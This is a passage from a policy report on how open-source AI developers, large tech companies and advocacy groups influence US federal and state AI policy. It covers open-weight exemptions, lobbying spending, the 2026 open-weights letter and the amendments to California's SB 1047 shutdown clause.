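The agency's staff then compared the evidence on safety, competition, research and national security. They cited individual comments in the footnotes of their July report, so readers can trace an argument to the organisation that made it, which they can't do for the Senate's closed forums. A citation doesn't prove that a comment changed anyone's mind, since officials may have cited whoever agreed with them.

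The report considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them and deciding later, and it recommended monitoring. The government would collect evidence about the risks, decide what signs of danger to look for, and restrict a model only if the evidence justified it. Officials concluded that the evidence so far didn't justify restricting the models already available.

Commerce's choice of question probably helped open-source developers as much as its open invitation to comment did. Commerce asked specifically what happens when anyone can download a model's weights, so its staff could hardly write a report that overlooked the difference between releasing a model and running one. Homeland Security asked its board about AI in infrastructure, which members could discuss without considering downloadable models.

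The department made a similar distinction in January 2025, when it issued a rule on exporting advanced chips and certain closed model weights. The rule excluded models whose weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review.

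### Asking questions that experts can answer

Congress could run consultations like this itself. In December 2025, Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, explained to a House subcommittee how Congress could do this. In her written testimony, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, she argued that most public consultations fail because officials ask people what they think rather than what they know.

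Noveck's main example was Peer-to-Patent, which she helped build for the US Patent Office. A patent examiner has to decide whether an invention is new, so the project asked the public for earlier work that the examiner should consider, rather than for opinions on whether the application deserved a patent. It tied each answer to a specific claim in the application. She says this produced useful evidence with very little spam.

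Legislators could do the same with a bill. Noveck suggests that a committee post a draft, or even one subsection, and ask where the language is unclear, what effects to expect, what evidence supports a change and what wording would be better. For a shutdown clause, the committee might ask which copies of a model its developer can switch off, a question that someone who has released a model could answer in two sentences.

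The House's Recommendation 174 is to study a platform for public feedback on pending bills, and its Recommendation 176 is to study one that committees could use to collect comments and evidence. Noveck proposed testing the second platform over a few hearings. Members of the public would suggest questions for witnesses, explain why each one matters and attach any evidence, and the committee could ignore the questions.

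Brazil's Senate has invited questions from the public for its hearings since 2015. In 2024 it received 69,000 questions across 440 hearings, or about 157 per hearing, and senators responded to roughly 90% of them. Staff also write to people who took part in earlier hearings on related subjects, which increases participation three- to fourfold. A congressional committee working on AI could use the same approach to reach open-source developers who don't follow Congress.

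Useful answers can also be hard to find among a large number of responses. A US presidential transition team that Noveck served on received 44,000 ideas and had no way to find the good ones. Madrid's platform attracted more than 28,000 proposals in seven years, but each needed the support of 1% of the population, and the city enacted only one. A correction to an AI bill would have no chance under a rule like that, because very few people know enough to support it.

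Noveck would use AI to remove duplicates, group comments by theme and flag those backed by evidence or expertise. This could make a consultation manageable for a small committee staff. But a summary by theme might drop a technical objection that only one person raised, so her suggestion that every summary link back to the original comments is very important. She also wants the committee to publish which suggestions it accepted, which it rejected and why. That would give outsiders a record connecting advice to the bill's text, which they almost never have for AI bills.

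Noveck has better evidence that people participated than that their participation affected legislation, since a Brazilian senator can answer a question without changing a law. She was also partly promoting her own work, as she offered Congress a free tool built by her students. She didn't discuss AI developers. Still, her method directly addresses the problem the critics describe, because developers could contribute without an invitation and the committee wouldn't need to know in advance whom to ask.

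### The president's science council

President Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2026. They include Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). These three, 23% of the members named, all have a stake in open models. Zuckerberg's appointment is a weaker sign that open-model interests are represented than it would have been in 2024, because Meta now makes closed models as well.

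Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is on the list, but Google co-founder Sergey Brin is. Trump left out both Altman and Elon Musk (Fortune, 2026). Only Huang and AMD's Lisa Su were also on Homeland Security's board.

The council therefore leans towards open weights more than the Biden-era board did, but it still has no community developers and few academics. The order that created the council calls for "diverse perspectives and expertise" (AERA, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026), but the council's only university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist. AIP, which publishes science policy news, described the membership as a striking departure from earlier councils. Trump can appoint up to 11 more people, so he could still add members from either group.

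### The August 2026 exemption

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models before release. The order calls for working "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). On August 4 officials reviewed the resulting system with leading AI companies at the White House.

Under the White House's AI framework, participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks and excludes open ones, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework was most likely to affect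 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary test would be risky, especially if somebody later found a safety problem. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and calls the system voluntary "in name only". If that is right, open developers are exempt from something close to a licence requirement. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after officials approved.

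*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that only a handful of companies took part. Some smaller and open-source labs feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model, and they couldn't check because the White House hadn't published the framework. It still hadn't by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

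The exemption probably does little for EleutherAI, whose models are far from the state of the art and would fall outside the framework anyway. It matters more to Nvidia, or any company that wants to release a very powerful open model. But it may not last, because officials reportedly told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

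### Do board seats predict policy?

Open models got lenient treatment under both presidents, even though open-source interests had fewer advisory seats under Biden, so the difference in seats can't explain much. They had few seats on Homeland Security's board, yet the Biden administration declined to restrict open weights in July 2024 and excluded them from its export rule six months later. This is evidence against the idea that open-model companies' seats on the science council in March led to their exemption in August.

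The order of events under Trump doesn't support the theory either. The administration's AI Action Plan endorsed open-weight models in July 2025, eight months before the council's first members were named. Trump may have appointed people who already agreed with that position, in which case the appointments would help predict policy without having caused it. Brin's seat also didn't keep Google's models out of the testing system.

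Private access is at least as plausible an explanation. Huang met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August meeting, and Nvidia staff took part in the framework discussions, where open models came up, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Lutnick's department manages the model reviews. Nobody has reported what Huang asked for, though, and Nvidia is important enough that he could have got those meetings without a seat on any council, while a volunteer developer couldn't.

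### The October task force

In October Trump created a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are also federal officials. A group made up only of officials doesn't have to meet in public or balance its membership. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Open-source developers could fit into two of those categories, but nothing guarantees that the task force will consult them.

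Co-chair Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, planned to start by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Curi also describes a split inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight, while the investor David Sacks, who co-chairs the science council, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that new rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition.

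At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the science council. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the report's three subjects. Developers give up control of a model when they post its weights, so Huang, Zuckerberg and Andreessen may help write advice that affects their own businesses. Unlike the task force, the council is subject to the advisory committee law, so it has to consider the report in an open meeting, and anyone, including EleutherAI, can send it a written statement beforehand. The task force has 120 days for its work, which would end in February 2027.

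Meanwhile, the administration is relying on companies to police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Nvidia's auditors could check how it tests an open model before posting the weights, but they would have no access to the computers of people who download it.

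## Lobbyists, trade groups and volunteers: who argues for open source

Witnesses and board members need an invitation, but anyone can ask a congressional staffer for a meeting, whether Meta or a volunteer who writes code for EleutherAI. But Meta can afford to keep asking, which matters because a bill's wording may change many times before a vote.

### What staff want from a visitor

In May and June 2023, an advocate worried about catastrophic AI risks held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers, then published an account of them. Many staffers asked whether the advocate had draft legislation and wanted to see proposals in a short text that looked like a bill. Halfway through the meetings, the advocate began bringing a printed page that introduced the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and summarised its ideas for regulation.

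The advocate's meetings mostly got staffers to think more about AI and to move it up their lists of priorities, which can run to a hundred items. The advocate didn't claim to have changed any bill. Another advocate, who had tried the same work in 2018, wrote that staffers want finished text, which they may then rewrite or throw away, and that they get annoyed when a visitor brings them a new problem and expects them to solve it.

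An open-source developer worried about a shutdown clause should therefore bring replacement wording, such as "copies of the model that the developer operates". The wording can be drafted in an evening, but presenting it to enough staff takes much longer, since even 50 meetings in two months is more than one every working day.

Still, the advocate got those meetings without a large company's budget. Most of the AI governance specialists the advocate asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Hardly anyone was trying to in 2023, although a determined person with two free months in Washington could reach dozens of offices.

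Companies and trade groups now do this work with paid staff. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed a draft AI framework from the House and offered points for discussion, according to MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*. In a list of priorities sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in July, BSA (2026) also asked for narrow safeguards for the most advanced models, "role-based" rules, and a single national standard that would override state laws.

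Role-based rules give different duties to a model's makers and its users. A drafter who followed advice to adopt such rules would be less likely to write "developer" when they mean "operator", so a corporate trade group that gives this advice can sometimes teach staff a distinction that volunteer developers need them to know.

Anthropic wrote an AI bill, which Politico published in October 2026. A complete draft saves legislative staff a lot of work, and its definitions may survive because later editors start from them. A company that sells only hosted access could unintentionally harm open releases by writing a definition that suits its own business. Publication at least let open-source developers read Anthropic's wording.

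### What the companies spend

Lobbyists report their spending to Congress every quarter. The 2025 figures below come mainly from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The figures for the first half of 2026 combine two counts by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, republished the count for January to March, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers April to June. Figures for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz come from the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government.

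| Company | 2025, $ million | January–June 2026, $ million | Stake in open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | About 13.1 | Released Llama, now makes closed models too |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 or 16.6 | 9.4 | Mainly sells closed models |
| Microsoft | 9.4 or 10.1 | About 5.6 | Mainly sells closed models and products built on them |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | About 2.6 | Sells chips that run open models, and publishes models |
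| Anthropic | Less than 3.6 | 3.6 | Sells closed models |
| OpenAI | Nearly 3 | 2.2 | Mainly sells closed models, but has released an open one |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 6.2 for 2023–2025 together | 0.7 for January–March only | Invests in startups that use open models, and in OpenAI |

The higher 2025 figures for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Issue One, as reported by Raw Story. They probably differ from the lower figures because the two counts include different subsidiaries' filings. Anthropic's 2025 figure is an upper limit, because the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

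AI developers have increased their lobbying quickly. Nvidia spent about seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, and Anthropic filed its first lobbying report only in 2024. Issue One found that in the second quarter of 2026, the six companies in the table other than Andreessen Horowitz paid for 324 lobbyists, including 111 for Alphabet. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress.

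Spending stayed high from July to September. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies total only $4.4 million. POGO may be adding fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, so its total is more useful for tracking the trend than for comparing these companies with Meta.

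This report has no comparable figures for EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla or the Open Source Initiative, because Issue One counted only large companies and trade associations. Groups that lobby very little also may not have to register. The four groups' activity suggests that their operations are much smaller. The Open Source Initiative has a US policy manager, and the other three took part in the Senate's forums and the Commerce Department's consultation.

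Meta spent about $66,000 a day on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. If EleutherAI hired one person to explain open models to congressional staff, at a Horizon fellow's salary of $113,000 a year, Meta would still be spending more than 200 times as much.

### What the reports leave out

None of these figures shows how much anyone spent on open-weight models. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) noted that the five largest technology companies also lobby on privacy, taxes, trade, content moderation and copyright. Issue One says Meta used negotiations over a children's online safety bill to seek immunity from lawsuits, and Meta's total would include the cost of that work along with any lobbying for Llama. Andreessen Horowitz's reports cover cryptocurrency as well as AI.

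Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That total combines data centres, chip exports, state laws and every other AI issue. Companies must say which subjects they lobbied on, but not what they asked for, so a company that wanted to restrict open weights and one that wanted to protect them could file nearly identical reports.

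Lobbying reports also leave out election spending, which can be far larger. According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, and the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen gave another $25 million. The firm reported spending less than 1% of that total on lobbying in early 2026.

The Revolving Door Project argues that Andreessen's seat on the president's science council lets him press the industry's case directly, without a lobbyist. It also cites a Bloomberg report in which a former White House official said that the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, had a veto over AI proposals. That is one unnamed person's account, but if it is roughly right, the firm has more influence than its place near the bottom of the table suggests.

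### The latecomers of 2024

Early in 2024, supporters of open source complained to Axios that closed-model companies had played an outsized role in the debate. Sam Altman had met dozens of lawmakers and argued for licensing, and Anthropic had recently been visiting their offices too.

Ben Horowitz, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, partly blamed his own side. "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough," he told Axios while in Washington to meet lawmakers and White House officials. His firm could take part in policy discussions within weeks of deciding to, without anyone's permission, but a volunteer group that stayed away for lack of money couldn't join them just by deciding to.

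Horowitz also called parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including its approach to open source, obvious regulatory capture, meaning that established companies had bent the rules to their own advantage. Some people feared that the Commerce Department's study of open-weight models was a first step towards restricting them, but the department recommended monitoring instead.

Cohere, which builds language models, hired its first head of government relations that spring. Axios (2024) reported in May that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, planned meetings on Capitol Hill to promote open source and competition. McCune said Andreessen Horowitz was meeting both parties' leaders in the House and Senate but wasn't yet pushing any particular bill. His biggest disappointment with the Senate's new AI roadmap was that it barely addressed whether open-source AI would remain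 legal.

Politico described a larger, loosely coordinated campaign that year, led by IBM and Meta, that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaigners told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

The legislators who would soon write the House's AI report seemed receptive. Jay Obernolte, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, said more of his colleagues now doubted that advanced AI was so dangerous, and he called licensing "the wrong path". Ted Lieu had said in 2023 that the technology "freaked" him out, but by 2024 he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent before supporting it.

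The timing is consistent with the campaign having changed minds, but Obernolte is weak evidence of this because he had studied AI and may not have needed persuading. Lieu is better evidence because his public position changed, but he later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which AI-safety groups praised. If the campaign had a lasting effect on him, it may be in that bill's definitions, which exclude a lab that only posts model weights, rather than in a general reluctance to regulate.

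### Did the campaign weaken rules that the country needed?

Many safety advocates argue that Congress had begun to take severe risks seriously in 2023, but that companies with billions of dollars at stake then persuaded it not to act. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has stressed that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). If that is the main danger, a law passed in 2024 would have been more useful than the same law passed in 2026, because it could have covered the models developers released in between.

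There is some evidence that industry lobbying has weakened safety laws. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, became much narrower after Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others lobbied on it, according to the Revolving Door Project. But this is a poor example of an open-source campaign, because OpenAI sells closed models and may want lighter rules for reasons unrelated to open weights.

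Steinhauser also overstates how one-sided the money is. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the first half of 2026, and it endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent safety tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Philanthropies worried about AI risk have paid for congressional fellows.

Some people who share the safety advocates' concern have also criticised how the advocates made their case. In online discussion of the Politico article, one wrote that the movement had failed to explain the danger clearly, and another that it had begun campaigning publicly before testing its arguments on well-informed sceptics. Lieu's question about what harm a law would prevent was reasonable. A campaigner who answered by naming a specific misuse of a specific kind of model, and suggesting a clause to address that misuse,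 would have given his staff something concrete to consider.

The advocates would need to show that a drafter removed a clause after IBM, Meta or one of their allies objected, and that the clause would have prevented a harm. For the 2024 federal campaign, the public evidence shows only that legislators' attitudes changed, and there was no federal licensing law to weaken.

### The July 2026 letter

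By the summer of 2026, most of the industry was defending open weights. On July 22, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Microsoft published an open letter defending open-weight models.

CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* counted more than two dozen technology companies behind the letter. Cybersecurity Dive soon counted 76, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 235 by August 2. The final list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 273 names, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla also signed, but Anthropic did not.

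The list slightly overstates how many independent organisations agreed. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Red Hat to IBM, and all four signed. So did the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group that Andreessen Horowitz belongs to. Only about ten of the names, roughly 4%, are recognisably foundations, nonprofits or community projects. The count would be higher if it included companies that grew out of volunteer software projects.

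The signers say open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying top prices for every task. They add that defenders against cyberattacks need models they can inspect and adapt. They concede the central objection, that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that people can't easily trace or reverse modified versions. In response, they propose basing protections on demonstrated harms, much as the House task force had recommended.

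They ask policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. EleutherAI could benefit from all three. Anyone can agree with the last request because it doesn't specify when a restriction stops being premature.

That vagueness may explain how OpenAI could sign the letter. OpenAI signed after the letter's launch, according to Willison, who read it as an attempt to head off government limits on open weights. The company had released an open model, and its spokesperson had told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was no argument against openness. But it also wanted a national framework for evaluating models, and it hadn't explained how open releases would fit into one. A staffer therefore can't infer from OpenAI's signature how the company would want a clause on open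 weights to be worded.

OpenAI also complains about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Trump administration officials have treated Chinese companies' use of it as theft. Supporters of open models fear that a broad rule against distillation would also restrict models whose developers copied nobody. The letter defends the technique as a normal part of AI development but accepts targeted rules against unlawful copying. OpenAI and a startup that regularly distils models could both support that position while lobbying for different definitions of "unlawful".

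Three days after the letter, 37 companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote the security benefits of open models. Nvidia wrote in its announcement that the world needs both closed and open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position. A chip company, for instance, benefits from more models of every kind.

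### The software companies' appeal

BSA's members mostly want to use models rather than give them away. In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (August 2026), BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, wrote that software companies combine open and closed models and want to keep choosing between them. She argued that open models cut costs because a company can use a cheap one for simple tasks. She asked governments to publish guidance on checking where an open model came from, to let agencies buy products built on open models, and to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release".

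Her last request closely resembles Howard's argument that the law should govern deployment. A volunteer who posts weights would welcome that approach, and so would Microsoft, which could release a model and leave responsibility for a harmful use with whoever deployed it.

The group's December appeal to lawmakers, which Dille reported on December 2, came less than two weeks after the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by House committee chairmen on Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese company whose products American carriers bought cheaply and then had to remove at public expense. They found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely and that the United States has no open alternative that is competitive on price and performance.

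If Congress restricted the Chinese models before an American replacement existed, BSA's members could lose a cheap option. University researchers could lose more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, told Axios in July that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". An American company that publishes competing models, however, could gain customers. The Microsoft letter never mentions China, so signers with opposite interests on this question could all support it.

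### Rich allies with different aims

Some of the world's richest companies now argue in Washington that open weights should stay legal, so critics who say open source lacks a voice there are wrong on that question. The five largest companies in the table that signed the letter spent about nine times as much on lobbying in the first half of 2026 as Anthropic did. Most of that money went to lobbying on other subjects, but a staffer drafting a ban on open weights would certainly hear objections.

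Community developers still have reason to want their own representatives, because the companies' support for open source depends on their business plans. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both now have a stake in closed models too. If either decided that restrictions would help it more than openness, EleutherAI would lose a powerful ally.

Their aims already differ on licences, because companies often use "open" more loosely than the Open Source Initiative does. When the AI Alliance praised the Commerce Department's 2024 report, it cited IBM's Granite as an example of an open model, although the OSPO Alliance lists Granite as non-compliant. The Microsoft letter's definition of open-weight models doesn't mention licence terms. A law that subsidised models under that definition could give public money to a company whose licence forbids some uses.

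The Open Source Initiative and Ai2 didn't sign the letter. They may have objected to it, had other reasons for not signing, or never been invited to sign.

Publishing training data is harder for the companies. EleutherAI and Ai2 already describe their data, so they could meet a legal duty to do so almost at once. Several large companies refused to give GAO details of how they screen theirs and would probably fight such a duty. The letter asks the government to invest in shared datasets, which would help researchers, but it doesn't ask any signer to publish its own. A staffer who hears about openness only from these companies may not learn that some developers think it includes the training data.

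On copyright, neither community developers nor companies want to pay for every text in a training set, and EleutherAI couldn't afford to. Andreessen Horowitz has paid lobbyists to oppose a California bill on training data and copyright. But a nonprofit that publishes its dataset shows authors which of their works it copied, which makes it easier to sue than a company that keeps its data secret. The nonprofit might therefore want legal protection for developers who disclose their data. The company has little reason to spend money lobbying for that protection, and some reason to oppose it, because it would make the company's secrecy look worse.

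Paperwork also affects large companies and volunteers differently. A large company can have its lawyers complete a long form for each model, but a volunteer might stop releasing models instead. BSA's request for guidance on where open models come from makes sense for a bank that wants to know what it is installing. But if the guidance became a purchasing requirement, the bank's supplier might ask an unpaid developer for full documentation and drop the model if nobody replied.

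The group's request to the Senate for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content raises the same difficulty as the shutdown rule. A company that hosts a model can mark everything the model produces, but a volunteer who releases the weights can only include marking code, which anyone who downloads them can delete. BSA members that run their own models could accept a rule requiring "developers" to ensure that the marks appear, and might never notice that a volunteer couldn't comply.

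## What open-source developers changed in state bills

The clearest records of open-source developers changing a law come from California and Colorado, not Congress. Developers in both states objected to specific clauses, and dated versions of the bills show what legislators rewrote afterwards.

### How state legislatures take advice

State legislators usually have fewer staff than members of Congress and can't call on anything like GAO's science team. Many sessions are also short. Colorado's constitution, for example, limits regular sessions to 120 days, so a developer who hears about a bill a month late has lost a quarter of the time to change it.

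In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that proposed the bill and helps write and defend it. The legislator who introduces the bill is called its "author", whereas in Congress that legislator is called the sponsor.

California's committee staff publish an analysis of a bill before its hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) is 36 pages long. It quotes letters from both sides, marks the proposed changes to the text and gives a phone number for the two staffers who wrote it. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, answers individual offices in confidence.

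The analysis also lists 41 organisations that supported the bill (two only if it was amended) and 21 that opposed it. EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Meta aren't on either list, though trade groups may have represented Meta.

### SB 1047 as Wiener introduced it

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. He wanted to stop the most advanced AI models from helping to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action.

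Technical organisations backed the bill, including the Center for AI Safety, which does machine-learning research, and Redwood Research and FAR AI, which run experiments on models. But these groups specialised in AI risk, and people can know a lot about how models fail without being subject to a rule on releasing them.

The first version of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) contained a shutdown clause that an open-weight developer couldn't obey. A developer had to be able to stop a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to include any individual or company, so the duty, read literally, covered copies held by anyone.

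The definition of a derivative was just as broad. It covered any copy, modified or not, and excluded only a model that was "entirely independently trained". If an unrelated developer spent heavily on retraining a downloaded model, the result still counted as a derivative of the original.

A developer could avoid the shutdown duty by certifying in advance that its model had no hazardous capability, including any that might appear only after outside experts modified it. Unlike closed developers, open-weight developers can't stop outsiders from retraining their models.

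The drafters knew about open-source AI models, since they defined them, but still wrote a clause that didn't fit them. Their definition covered any model that its developer makes freely available and that others may freely modify and redistribute. This is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it requires nothing about training data.

### The objections and the rewritten definitions

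SB 1047 drew loud objections that spring. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a supporter's attempt to answer all of them, describes a week of forceful complaints prompted by a claim that the legislature was rushing the bill. According to the post, that claim was apparently false. Jeremy Howard and the AI Alliance were among the critics who argued from the perspective of open-source developers, and Fei-Fei Li joined them in August.

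By June 5 the bill exempted models from the shutdown duty if the developer had licensed them on standard terms, without selecting recipients or negotiating with them individually. This describes an open licence, though few volunteers would recognise it from the wording. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and said it didn't go far enough.

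After the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, the Assembly's privacy committee replaced the earlier test with a simpler one. The duty would cover only derivatives "controlled by a developer". The new text counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty would not cover a copy on someone else's computer.

| Version (2024) | Copies a shutdown had to reach | When retraining made someone else the responsible developer |
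|---|---|---|
| February 7 | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Never |
| June 5 | Copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, except under standard licences | After using more than 25% of the original training's computing power |
| June 18 committee amendments | Derivatives the developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 operations, which a new state agency could adjust from 2027 |
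| August 15 amendments | Copies the developer controls, and the bill no longer names shutdown as a court remedy | Only if the retraining cost at least $10 million, which no agency could change |

To explain why they made the June change, the committee's staff wrote that the shutdown requirement had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". This is good evidence that open-source concerns changed the text. But the letter they quoted on this point came from the Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations. Open-source developers may well have spoken to Wiener privately, since he credited their complaints for the clarification.

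The analysis is also evidence that legislative staff can find technical errors. The staff noticed that a company could avoid most of the bill's duties by training a model and copying it onto different hardware, because the copy would count as a derivative. They also doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others could retrain with nearly a third of the original computing power, as the committee's threshold allowed. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that far less retraining, roughly 200,000 tokens, was enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and according to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion of them, or 65 million times as many.

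### What the August amendments did for each group

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, credits conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups for the next round of amendments. Under the new $10 million threshold, anyone who spent less than that on retraining a covered model would have no duties under the bill. Only a person's own spending counted toward the threshold, because a downloaded model might already have had an unknown amount of retraining by someone else.

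This change helped startups and university labs that adapt other people's models. It did much less for Meta, which could still be held responsible for its model after someone else had spent $9 million modifying it. The amendments reduced that risk by requiring "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance", and by limiting liability to harms that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. EleutherAI gained little from any of these changes, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

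The June amendments had also created a five-member board with one seat for "a member of the open-source community". In August Wiener enlarged the board to nine, adding experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, which would have diluted the open-source member's vote. He also dropped the planned regulator (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), but developers would still have needed yearly outside audits.

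It's harder to say who secured the August changes. The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* attributed many of them to Anthropic, which had promised to support the bill if its author amended it. Neither account shows who asked for the $10 million threshold. Anthropic, a closed developer, may have secured some of the relief that open developers wanted, or the two may have asked for different things in the same two weeks.

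The pace of amendments made it hard for volunteers to take part. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. When 80,000 Hours released an interview with Calvin recorded on August 19, it warned listeners that some of it was already out of date.

### The supporters' reply and the veto

Supporters thought the critics were attacking an outdated version of the bill. The committee's staff wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy", because the models they download wouldn't contain a permanent kill switch. The staff added that the bill covered only models trained with roughly ten times the computing power of any then in existence, and that its risk assessments resembled what companies already claimed to do.

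By June that answer was fair on shutdown but weaker on release, because the bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could enable a catastrophe. An open-weight developer would have to predict what other people might do with the model after removing its safeguards. Supporters could reply that a developer should have to consider this before irreversibly releasing a dangerous model. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) described how the bill divided the AI community. Yoshua Bengio backed it and Li opposed it, so technical knowledge alone didn't settle the matter.

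Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Open-source developers had reason to be wary of this argument, because the size threshold kept EleutherAI outside the bill's scope, and a law based on danger alone might have covered it.

### The governor's experts and SB 53

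Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead work on a replacement. Chayes heads computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley, and Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice, runs the Carnegie Endowment. None of the three ran an open-model project, but Li had opposed SB 1047, so open-source developers had an advocate among the group's leaders.

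The group published a draft in March 2025 and took public comments before finishing its report in June. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of serious incidents. A developer can comply with most of these measures without controlling every copy of its model.

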